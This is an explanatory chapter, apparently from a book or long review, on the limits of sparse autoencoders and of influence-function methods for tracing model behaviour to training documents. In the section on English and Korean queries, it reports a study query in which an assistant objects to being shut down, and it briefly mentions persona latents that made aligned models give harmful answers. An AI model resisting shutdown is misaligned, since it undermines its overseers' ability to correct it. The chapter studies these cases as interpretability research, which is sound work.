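A circuit of attention heads and neurons can be hard to interpret even when it is unique, because each head or neuron also contributes to unrelated behaviours. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could supply better units of analysis. If each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, an SAE should be able to recover those directions.

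Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can separate features that occur independently. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from four perpendicular features that occurred independently, then trained an SAE with four dictionary entries on them. The SAE recovered all four features. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned two of the four entries incorrectly, although the features were still perpendicular.

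Such dependence is common in web text. A passage about algebra is also about mathematics, and a passage in French is more likely to mention Paris. Researchers who study the resulting errors call a dictionary entry a "latent" and use "feature" only for a property the model itself represents, because the two may not match.

### A general latent with exceptions

The mildest error is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones, such as algebra and geometry in place of mathematics. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". A researcher who knows about both can combine them, but if she finds and ablates only one, she will underestimate how much the model relies on the first letter.

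Absorption is harder to notice. Another latent in the same family of SAEs seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", a word the model could spell. A latent for the word "short" activated instead, and its direction contained a "starts with S" component. That component was about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of spelling information. Ablating the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but the ablation had no significant effect when the team first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

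The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let $f_1$ be the feature "starts with S" and $f_2$ the feature "short", with perpendicular directions of length one. The activation is $h = f_1 + f_2$ on "short" and $h = f_1$ on other words that start with "S". Chanin and colleagues consider SAEs with

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((f_1 - \delta f_2)^\top h\big), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_2^\top h), \qquad \hat h = z_1 f_1 + z_2\,(f_2 + \delta f_1),$$

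where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On "short", $z_1 = 1-\delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, so

$$\hat h = (1-\delta) f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2 .$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, but the total activity falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises. Suppose 1,000 tokens in the training text start with "S", and 50 of them are "short".

| | No absorption (δ = 0) | Full absorption (δ = 1) |
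|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" latent on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" latent on "short" | 1 | 1 |
| Total activity on 50 cases of "short" | 100 | 50 |
| Total activity on the other 950 tokens | 950 | 950 |
| Sum that the penalty acts on | 1,050 | 1,000 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

With full absorption, the decoder column for "short" has length $\sqrt2$. If every column must have length one, the "short" latent must have an activation of 1.41 instead of 1. The sum is then about 1,021, which is less than 1,050, so training still favours absorption. SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest entries have no penalty to reduce, but absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in those SAEs too.

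The general feature does not have to be present every time the specific one is. In another artificial dataset, the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone otherwise. The general latent's activation still dropped from 1 to 0.67 when both features were present.

The team found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. It probably missed some cases, because its measure counted only those in which the main latent did not activate at all and a single other latent replaced it. But first letters may be an unusually bad case, because a token's identity completely determines its first letter, while the relation between, say, blackmail and threats is looser.

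### A small dictionary mixes correlated features

Narrower dictionaries have less absorption, but they can mix correlated features in one latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traced this problem to the reconstruction error, which an SAE can lower by mixing two correlated features when it has too few latents to represent them separately.

An SAE with a single latent for two perpendicular features can have a lower reconstruction error when the latent represents neither feature exactly. In one example, the first feature is present on 40% of inputs, and the second is present only on a quarter of those. If the latent points exactly along the first feature, it misses the second, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the latent about 17° towards the second feature makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the first is alone but much better when both are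 present, which lowers the average error to 0.07.

In the team's experiments with one latent, independent features did not mix in this way. Negatively correlated features did mix, with the second appearing as a negative component. A stronger sparsity penalty prevented mixing only when the features were positively correlated and each could also occur alone.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of hedging. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and compared the original latents with those of a copy trained on the same text without the additions. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. The old latents did move along the directions of the new ones more than along random directions. The effect was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents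 or fewer, but it remained at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages removed a component from an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used in linking to style sheets.

This error makes superposition harder to study, because the SAE may make two latents overlap even when the model's own directions are perpendicular. A latent for Christmas might include part of the direction for December because the model's features overlap or because the SAE's dictionary was too small.

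Changing the size of the dictionary reduces either absorption or the mixing of correlated features, but worsens the other. "Matryoshka" SAEs reduce absorption by requiring smaller groups of latents, such as the first few hundred, to reconstruct the activation by themselves, but these groups act as small dictionaries and mix correlated features. Chanin and colleagues gave the smaller groups less weight in training and, with a suitable weighting, improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs. They do not expect any single weighting to remove both errors.

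### What the training text leaves out

An SAE is unlikely to learn a feature that is rarely active in its training text. Anthropic's researchers found few refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they trained dictionaries only on pretraining text. Web pages seldom show an assistant declining a request, so a latent for refusal would have barely improved reconstruction.

The team did find features for harmful requests in general, which were active mainly in conversations between a user and the assistant. These received input from features for many particular kinds of harmful content, which were active mainly in ordinary pretraining text. The researchers hypothesise that the model learns about different kinds of harm separately during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a new, general concept of a harmful request. Drug synthesis and fraud, for example, might have little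 in common in web text, but an assistant should refuse to help with either.

The connections they found fit this account. The lack of refusal latents in the earlier dictionaries is weaker evidence, because those dictionaries could have missed a feature that the model already had. A better test would be to run the base model on conversations and train a dictionary on those activations. Either way, a dictionary trained on web text may lack the features that matter in conversation, which is a problem for anyone auditing a deployed model.

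The mix of languages in an SAE's training data also matters. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) trained one set of SAEs on Wikipedia text in 21 languages and another on English Wikipedia alone, with the same design and number of training steps. For each language, it subtracted the average sparse code on the other languages from the average code on that language, then used the difference to make a model prompted in one language answer in another. In Gemma 2 9B, the multilingual SAEs did better on every reported measure, including translation quality and how often the model answered in the intended language. The gains in Llama 3.1 8B were smaller.

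These comparisons use the layer where steering worked best, and they do not directly show which language features the English-only SAEs lacked. Going by the training settings, each SAE was also trained on only about 123 million tokens from a corpus of 2.1 billion, so longer training might narrow the gap.

A second measurement is more direct. The researchers correlated the steering vectors of all the languages with one another and computed

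$$s = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\sum_k \lambda_k},$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. If all the vectors point the same way, $s$ is 0 and the languages are indistinguishable by this measure. In Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, $s$ was lower at every layer than in the model's own activations, and steering with these SAEs hardly worked. The model therefore separates languages better than this dictionary does. The researchers suspect that English-heavy training text and the design of the SAEs both contribute, but they did not separate the two.

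### Do two dictionaries agree?

Two SAEs trained on the same text can have different latents. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work, including a study by Paulo and Belrose, in which most latents differed between separately trained SAEs even when only the random seed was changed.

Training can enforce agreement, though. Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary for four models of about 1 billion parameters from different families. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four shared one list of latents. The team divided the training text into stretches that matched across the four tokenizers. About half the time, the method selected a stretch's active latents using all four models jointly. Otherwise, it used one model, picked at random, to select the latents for all four. Each model's code had to reconstruct the activations of all four models.

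When latents were selected using each model's activations alone, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations on average, compared with 83.1% for four separate SAEs. The activations of a shared latent also correlated between models 1.8 times as strongly as those of the best-matching latents from separate SAEs. Because the training objective rewards agreement, these results do not show that separate SAEs would learn the same dictionary for all four models. Together with the disagreement between seeds, they suggest that many lists of latents describe a model about equally well, just as many circuits can reproduce one behaviour. Researchers should at least check whether a latent reappears in a dictionary trained from another seed before treating it as one of the model's own units.

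### Days of the week as points on a circle

Some properties may not have a single direction for an SAE to find. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied families of related values, such as days, years, colours and temperatures, in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for each family lay roughly on a smooth curve or surface, like the circle of months. Moving an activation gradually from the average for one value towards the average for another changed the model's output smoothly, so the model appears to use the curve or surface.

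In an ideal dictionary, the same few latents would span the space that contains a curve and be active at every point on it. The researchers trained SAEs of five designs, and none learned such a dictionary. They needed many more latents than the curve had dimensions, and most of those latents were active on only part of it. For calendar years, most SAEs learned latents for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. The year 1987 would then activate a latent for the final 7 and others for the 1980s.

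Steering with one such latent can give odd results. Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a researcher wants to turn Monday into Wednesday. If she adds Wednesday's direction at strength 1, the result points at Tuesday and lies about 25% outside the circle. At strength 3, it points closer to Wednesday than to any other day but lies nearly three times as far from the centre as the days do. Adding Wednesday's direction at strength 1 and subtracting Monday's would give exactly Wednesday, but she would have to know that the two latents belong to one family.

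To find such families, Bhalla and colleagues recorded whether each latent was active ($s_i = 1$) or silent ($s_i = -1$) and fitted the model

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active. A positive $J_{ij}$ means that two latents tend to be active together after allowing for all the others, and a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other, as latents for Monday and Wednesday would. In a small test on days, colours and temperatures, these couplings grouped the latents correctly, but the similarity of their decoder directions did not. On a full dictionary, the method also found a family of latents that nobody had been looking for, which tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

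Bhalla and colleagues argue that dictionaries differ across seeds because a curved family, such as a circle, can be divided into patches in many ways. This is plausible for days and years, but they did not test it separately. They also regard grouping latents after training as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

### One description, many effects

A latent's description comes from the text that activates it, which may say little about what the latent does to the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured the effects directly in Gemma 2 2B. They replaced the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction and recorded the output scores, then repeated the run with one latent removed. The difference is that latent's effect in that context:

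$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi\big(\hat h^{(c)} \text{ without latent } j\big) - \phi\big(\hat h^{(c)}\big),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the rest of the model. Comparing two reconstructions keeps the SAE's own error out of the result. By repeating this over many contexts, they could see whether the effects of one latent pointed in a consistent direction.

Sparse autoencoder latents rarely had one consistent effect on the model's output. Latents that helped the model recall which country a city is in had fairly orderly effects, but these usually varied along several directions. Latents involved in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt had mostly scattered effects. This makes sense for a copying latent, which should raise the score of "lamp" when the word to copy is "lamp" and of "river" when it is "river". It does the same job in both prompts, but its effects on the output have almost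 nothing in common, so averaging them over many prompts would make the latent look weak.

The comparison between the two groups of latents is not entirely even, because the researchers selected them using different procedures. They ended up with thousands of latents for cities and countries, and between 4 and 78 for each copying or rule-following task. In both groups and all three SAE designs, few latents had a single consistent effect, so this finding depends less on how the researchers chose the latents than the comparison does.

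### Can anyone predict a messy intervention?

If effects vary this much, it would help to know before steering which latents are likely to behave well. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, took 300 latents from an SAE for each of four models and added each latent's direction to the activations in a range of contexts. Some of the contexts activated the latent naturally and others did not. He measured stability as

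$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\right|,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the output scores in context $i$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change. A score of 1 means that steering always moves the scores along the same line, although the absolute value hides cases where it moves them in opposite directions. (He also used a version that counts such reversals against the latent.) To measure spread, he counted how many latents at a later layer changed by more than 0.05 and divided the count by the size of the effect on the output.

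He then tried to predict these results from statistics that require no steering. One was crowding, which is how closely the latent's direction resembles those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. It is a plausible predictor because closely packed directions interfere with one another. Other statistics included the lengths of the latent's encoder and decoder vectors, how often it is active together with other latents, and how strongly its direction directly affects the output scores.

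In all four models, a combination of these statistics predicted the results better than the latent's frequency or usual strength did. Duan also trained a predictor on some latents, used it to pick "clean" and "messy" ones from the rest, and steered with both groups in new contexts.

| Model | Best single predictor (rank correlation) | Stability, clean / messy | Spread, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|---|
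| GPT-2 small | Crowding, for later latents changed (0.47) | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on output, for later latents changed (0.39) | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71* |
| Gemma 2 2B | Encoder length, for stability (0.35) | 0.17 / 0.21* | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct effect on output, for later latents changed (0.46) | 0.22 / 0.21* | 0.21 / 0.28 |

Asterisks mark differences that could be due to chance. The selection used only geometric statistics for GPT-2 and a wider set of statistics for the other models. The clean latents were better on both measures only in GPT-2, where the evidence was stronger for stability than for spread.

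The best predictor probably varies because the dictionaries do. Directions were most crowded in the SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia and much less crowded in Gemma's, where many more latents were active together. Llama's latents varied most in how strongly they directly affected the output. Duan presents these differences only as context, since four cases cannot establish a cause and most of the models came with a different type of SAE. He isolated part of the dictionary's role by keeping Llama the same and replacing its SAEs with others four times as wide. The statistics still predicted side effects, but selecting clean latents now improved stability instead of spread. Findings about which latents steer cleanly may therefore not hold for a different dictionary.

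His measure of spread depends on a dictionary too. If the later SAE splits one feature into five latents, a change to that feature counts five times.

### What a label supports

Supervised methods often beat SAEs at tasks with a known target. *Feature Hedging* cites work in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting and steering concepts, and linear probes detected concepts better even with very few labelled examples. Hoang and colleagues cite a more troubling result by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs with randomly chosen, frozen encoders and decoders did about as well as trained ones on some tests of probing and editing. A good score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

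SAEs still preserve most of what a layer contributes. Replacing the activations at one layer with their average reduces a model's predictive ability. When Ognev and colleagues instead replaced them with the reconstructions of separately trained SAEs, the models avoided about 96% of that loss. SAEs can also suggest hypotheses that researchers might not think to test with a probe, as they did with the family for scientific uncertainty and the persona latents that made aligned models give harmful answers.

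A label like "medical advice" is a hypothesis about when a latent is active. If a researcher checks new passages that strongly activate the latent and finds that 95% contain medical advice, she can use the latent to find more such passages. But she can't infer from the label what the latent does in a given prompt. For example, Anthropic's researchers describe a feature in Haiku for Texas law and government that takes part in naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, even though law is irrelevant to that question. To claim that the latent makes the model give medical advice, the researcher would have to intervene on it in many kinds of prompt.

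When the latent is inactive, she can conclude even less from its label. Absorption could leave it inactive on every question about insulin, and she wouldn't discover this by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. To rule this out, she needs varied examples that she already knows contain medical advice. She can also use them to train a probe, which will probably detect medical advice better than the latent does.

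## Can a behaviour be traced to training documents instead?

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend on how a researcher trains it, but a model's training documents are fixed. A researcher could therefore try to trace a behaviour to documents instead of components. If a few documents account for most of an answer, they may explain it better than a circuit would. In a broadly trained model, though, many thousands of documents may each have contributed a little.

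The obvious way to test a document's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the answers. Doing this for each of several hundred million documents would take too much compute, so researchers estimate the effect from the trained model instead.

### What an influence function calculates

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training document counted for slightly more or less. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied this old statistical tool to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influence of document $z$ on an output $f$ is

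$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $f$ might be the log-probability of a particular answer. The last term, $\nabla \mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$, is the direction in which the loss on the document rises fastest. Training on the document moves the parameters the opposite way, which explains the minus sign. The first term, $\nabla f(\theta)$, is the direction that increases the answer's probability fastest.

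The matrix $H$ between them is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average loss on the training set curves as the parameters change. Its inverse shrinks parameter changes that would worsen predictions on the rest of the training text and enlarges those that would hardly affect them. Adding one more copy of $z$ to a training set of $N$ documents changes $f$ by about $I_f(z)/N$.

Suppose a model has two parameters and 1,000 training documents, and $f$ is the log-probability of "Paris", with gradient $(2, 1)$. The loss gradient is $(-3, 1)$ for document A and $(1, -4)$ for document B. If the Hessian is the identity matrix, the two influences are

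$$I_f(A) = -\big(2\cdot(-3) + 1\cdot 1\big) = 5, \qquad I_f(B) = -\big(2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot(-4)\big) = 2 .$$

A second copy of A would raise the log-probability of "Paris" by about 0.005, and a second copy of B would raise it by 0.002. If the loss on the other documents curved ten times as sharply along the first parameter, $H$ would have 10 and 1 on its diagonal. The first product in each sum would shrink by a factor of ten, and the influences would become −0.4 for A and 3.8 for B. B would then rank above A, and a second copy of A would make "Paris" slightly less likely.

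Ignoring the Hessian is therefore risky, but no one can calculate it exactly for a large model. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix with 16.8 million rows with two that have about 4,096 rows each.

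### How the estimate differs from retraining

The formula gives the slope of $f$ as the document's weight changes, so it is exact only for tiny changes. It also assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. Large networks have many equally good solutions, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them.

Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced $H^{-1}$ with $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $G$ is an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative curvature, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that ensures the inverse exists. The score now estimates the effect of training the finished model a little more on the document, with penalties for changing its predictions on other text and for moving its parameters far.

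Retraining without the document could give a very different result. An early document may have helped form a circuit that a lot of later learning depended on, and Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss such effects. They checked their estimates against the penalised extra training, not against retraining from scratch. In these checks, EK-FAC did better than a plain dot product of gradients, which is equivalent to using the identity matrix. In an 810-million-parameter model, the dot product's top-ranked documents had no noticeable connection with the query.

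The researchers also left out the attention parameters. They searched only part of the pretraining text, at least 10 million sequences in most experiments, so they may well have missed a more influential document.

### English documents and Korean questions

The 2023 study compared four models, ranging from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one query, an assistant objects to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but little else. For the largest model, the most influential sequences were related to the query's theme, and the top one was a passage of fiction in which a ship's computer seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay.

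The team tested whether influence crossed languages by translating this query and one other into Korean and Turkish, then measuring how much the ten most influential English sequences for each query influenced its translations. In the 810-million-parameter model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew with each larger model and was clearly visible at 52 billion parameters.

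This agrees with Anthropic's later finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does. But the evidence comes from two queries, and the researchers had picked the English sequences because they were influential in English. The result shows how much of those sequences' influence carried over, but not how much a Korean answer depends on English text as a whole.

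In *How do languages influence each other?*, Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023) found that a multilingual model relied on fine-tuning examples in other languages even when it had plenty in the language of the test. They fine-tuned the model, XLM-R, to classify sentences, using 2,000 examples in each of five languages. They estimated each example's influence with TracIn, which compares the gradients of training and test examples at several points during training and leaves out the Hessian.

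Choenni and colleagues also retrained the model without the top-ranked examples. The model became less confident in its correct answers, and the effect began to level off once they had removed about 100 of the 10,000 examples. This is better evidence than the scores alone, but tracing behaviour to 10,000 fine-tuning examples is far easier than tracing it to pretraining data. The model also only had to choose between two labels, not write in the test language, which may be why a fairly small model could use examples in other languages.

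Later work on pretraining data partly supports the 2023 result. A 2024 study found that the documents with the most influence on a factual answer often included some that gave the answer in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese. But the experiments with invented facts found almost no transfer between languages, even at 7 billion parameters. These findings are compatible if a theme such as the wish to survive transfers between languages more easily than a fact about one invented spice.

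### Documents that show a method

In the 2024 study just mentioned, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues compared the pretraining documents that influenced a model's factual and mathematical answers. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

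If a model learned from a document how to calculate slopes, the document should help with every slope problem, whatever the numbers. The researchers therefore took pairs of questions and correlated all 5 million documents' scores for one question with their scores for the other. The scores were correlated for many pairs of problems that required the same procedure, but not for most pairs of factual questions. Control questions that looked like the mathematics problems but needed no reasoning mostly showed no correlation either, so similar wording does not explain the whole pattern, although the format of the worked steps seems to explain some of it.

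The content of the documents also differed. Among the 500 most influential documents for each question, the team found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematics problems, they found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, the text did contain answers to individual steps, but in documents outside the top 500. For the slope problems, documents that gave the method as a formula or as code were in the top 100 for 16 of 20 problems for the smaller model and all 20 for the larger.

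The sample of 2.5 billion tokens is a small part of the pretraining text, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the top documents were so clearly relevant to the problems. The study also left out the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned versions of the models had written the answers. The scores measure influence on the probability of the whole written solution, including its style, rather than only on whether the model gets the problem right.

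*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that drew a similar contrast, in which knowledge depends on something like memorisation and reasoning on something more like generalisation. The idea that factual answers come from documents stating the fact has needed more revision.

### The most influential passage may not state the fact

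In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on English web text and could search all 365 million passages of that text. Their method, TrackStar, compares gradients after correcting them with an approximate Hessian and scaling each to length one. Without the scaling, long and irrelevant passages often ranked first because their gradients were large.

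They tested it on 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in, and compared it with two ordinary search methods that don't use the model. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and Gecko compares numerical summaries of the passage's and query's meanings. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one step on a single retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer.

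| Method | Facts stated in at least one of the top ten passages | Average change in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11 points |

The ordinary search methods were better at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages changed the model more. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the model's probability of producing it by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

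Many of the influential passages seem to have helped the model make a good guess. When the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top-ranked passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. The model may have inferred an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. Other passages mentioned only the answer, which could make the model more likely to say "English" or "New York" to any question of the right type. Some were noise, such as a podcast announcement that ranked first for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

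The one-step test favours TrackStar, because a method that compares gradients is well suited to predicting the effect of a gradient step. The test also measures what the model can still learn at the end of training. If the model learned early that Munich is in Germany, another passage containing that fact produces a small gradient, even if the model first learned the fact from similar passages. The study is therefore good evidence about which passages would change the finished model, but weaker evidence about which ones it originally learned from.

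The two kinds of ranking became more alike as the models grew and saw more text, because TrackStar more often found passages that stated the fact, but they still differed clearly at 8 billion parameters. Searching only for documents that contain the answer would therefore miss much of what influences the model, and using influence scores alone would often not turn up a document to cite for the fact.

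### Tracing an attention head to its training text

Influence can also be calculated for part of a network. Grosse and colleagues divided their scores by layer and found that influence was spread about evenly over the layers on average, with the more abstract connections concentrated in the middle. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, went down to single attention heads. They changed the formula in two ways:

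$$I_h(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} f_h(\theta)^\top \hat H_h^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} \mathcal{L}(z,\theta).$$

The gradients and the approximate Hessian $\hat H_h$ now cover only the head's own parameters, $\theta_h$. The output $f_h$ now measures how well the head performs its function, instead of the probability of an answer. An induction head's function is to attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token.

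The team studied induction heads, and the previous-token heads that supply them with information, in four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They scored every training sequence from the period when these heads form. Then they repeated that part of training, either blocking the gradients from the highest-scoring sequences or adding extra copies of them, and never changing more than 10% of the data.

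Removing these sequences delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random sequences had almost no effect. This shows that the scores identified data that affected the heads. Few studies of influence in pretraining include such a direct test.

The sequences were often ones that a person would throw away, including XML files, LaTeX source, database rows and strings of meaningless repeated letters. Repetition trains a head to copy, whatever the content. To test this, Chen and colleagues had another language model extract patterns from the top sequences and write programs to generate new text with the same structure. Adding the synthetic text raised the induction scores of all four models, for example from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest.

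But the heads could form without the original text. With further training, the models with deletions and those with duplications reached similar induction scores. Scores still rose noticeably when the researchers blocked a random 95% of the sequences in the period. The high-scoring sequences affected how early the heads formed, but nearly any large sample of web text seems to contain enough repetition to form them eventually. A researcher who compared the models only halfway through training might therefore conclude that XML produced the induction heads, even though the models hardly differed by the end.

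The method also counts only direct effects on the head's own parameters. A document that improved a previous-token head would help the induction head that depends on it, but the induction head's score would not include that help. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path and decided this would blur the two heads' contributions. They calculated scores for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain them. An induction head is also not a typical component, because it is useful on almost any kind of text. A head that matters only for refusing requests might depend on far fewer documents.

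### Do attribution methods agree?

Researchers who cannot retrain a model might at least check whether different methods select the same documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods that use gradients, the model's activations, separate embedding models like Gecko, or counts of shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models of up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and had each method score 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset.

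Methods of the same kind generally represented the documents in similar ways, but their rankings agreed only moderately. Methods of different kinds agreed little on either representations or rankings. The pattern was much the same in all the models. Word-counting methods often matched documents because both contained the same standard instruction. Gradient methods could group a refusal with a statement of the model's knowledge cut-off, which have little in common except that the model is not carrying out an ordinary task.

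Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the predictions were consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. Scores from plain gradient similarity predicted which document the Hessian-corrected method would rank higher fairly well, although the correlation between the two methods' rankings was negligible. They take this as a sign that two methods can agree on individual comparisons but not on the whole ranking.

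There may be a less encouraging explanation, because the test fits a separate predictor for each output, and that predictor can learn to reverse the order. Suppose two methods put 80% of pairs in the same order for one output and 20% for another. The average correlation is about zero, but the predictor orders 80% of pairs correctly for both outputs. A researcher who used the first method in place of the second would delete the wrong documents for half of the outputs.

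The study did not retrain any model without the selected documents, so it cannot show which method is right. Two methods could agree because both are accurate or because both make the same mistake. The study also covers only LoRA fine-tuning, and agreement between methods may be different for pretraining.

### What should count as success?

Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should be judged by whether it reveals a property of text, such as a kind of structure, that developers can use to choose better pretraining data. They would test that choice on a new corpus against methods that need less computing, counting the computing used to discover the property towards attribution's total. They report no experiments of their own, but say their position would be refuted if the other methods did as well with the same total computing.

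This standard is demanding, but a successful change to the data does not confirm the explanation behind it. Choosing repetitive text, for example, might improve a model for a reason unrelated to induction heads. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge this. Their list of questions that researchers tend to confuse is more useful to someone who wants to know why a model behaves as it does. Removing a document, giving it slightly more weight and changing the whole mixture of text are three different interventions, and an estimate for one does not apply to the others.

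Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model to its training documents. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Dropping half of all the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model's predictions of ordinary text 21% worse. The influence scores reflected common function words and isolated odd tokens as well as toxic passages. When the team instead penalised about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. The influence estimates did contain useful information about the cause, but removing whole documents was a poor way to use it.

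### A correct ranking without a cause

Even perfect scores for the right unit may not identify a cause if the behaviour has very many sources. Suppose training raised the log-probability of an answer by 10, with a hundred documents contributing 0.002 each and 98,000 others contributing 0.0001 each. A perfect ranking puts the hundred documents at the top, because each is 20 times as influential as any of the others. But together they supplied only 2% of the effect. Without them, an answer with a probability of 0.90 would fall to about 0.74 and would still be the model's first choice.

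The measured distributions are less extreme than this, but they also show influence spread over many sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model that Grosse and colleagues studied, the top 1% of sequences supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. They searched millions of sequences, so that 1% is tens of thousands. In the eight queries whose scores they plotted, no single sequence would have raised the log-probability of the whole answer by as much as 1. They concluded that the answers came from the combined contributions of many documents.

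The calculation also assumes that the contributions of documents add up, but they often don't when documents repeat one another. Two documents that state the same fact can be interchangeable, like the two attention heads that each copied "Mary". Each document would then get a score near zero, and the two scores would add up to almost nothing, even though the model would not learn the fact if both were deleted. A fact on the web may have thousands of copies and paraphrases.

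A larger corpus also produces more large scoring errors. If the scores of 10 million irrelevant documents contain normally distributed random errors, about 300 of them will be more than four standard deviations too high. These could easily outrank a document whose true influence is three standard deviations. With only 300 irrelevant documents, there would probably be no error that large. Chang and colleagues saw search results worsen in this way when they tested TRAK, an earlier gradient method. They scored each search as one divided by the rank of the first sentence that stated the fact. The average score fell from 0.401 with about 300 candidates to 0.001 with 19.6 million. They attribute most of the drop to particular design choices in TRAK, which the smaller test had not exposed.

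Researchers can get further by testing groups of documents rather than single ones. To study an induction head, for example, they can remove all XML, or all highly repetitive text, and train again. If the head still forms, the remaining text was enough to produce it, though a delay would mean that repetition affects how quickly it develops. Neither result would identify a single responsible document, and there may not be one if tens of thousands had the same effect. Running this test on the documents that most strongly activate a persona feature would require removing every villain, fraud and bully from the pretraining text, along with much else that the model learns from the same pages.

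## Would a model trained on less be easier to explain?

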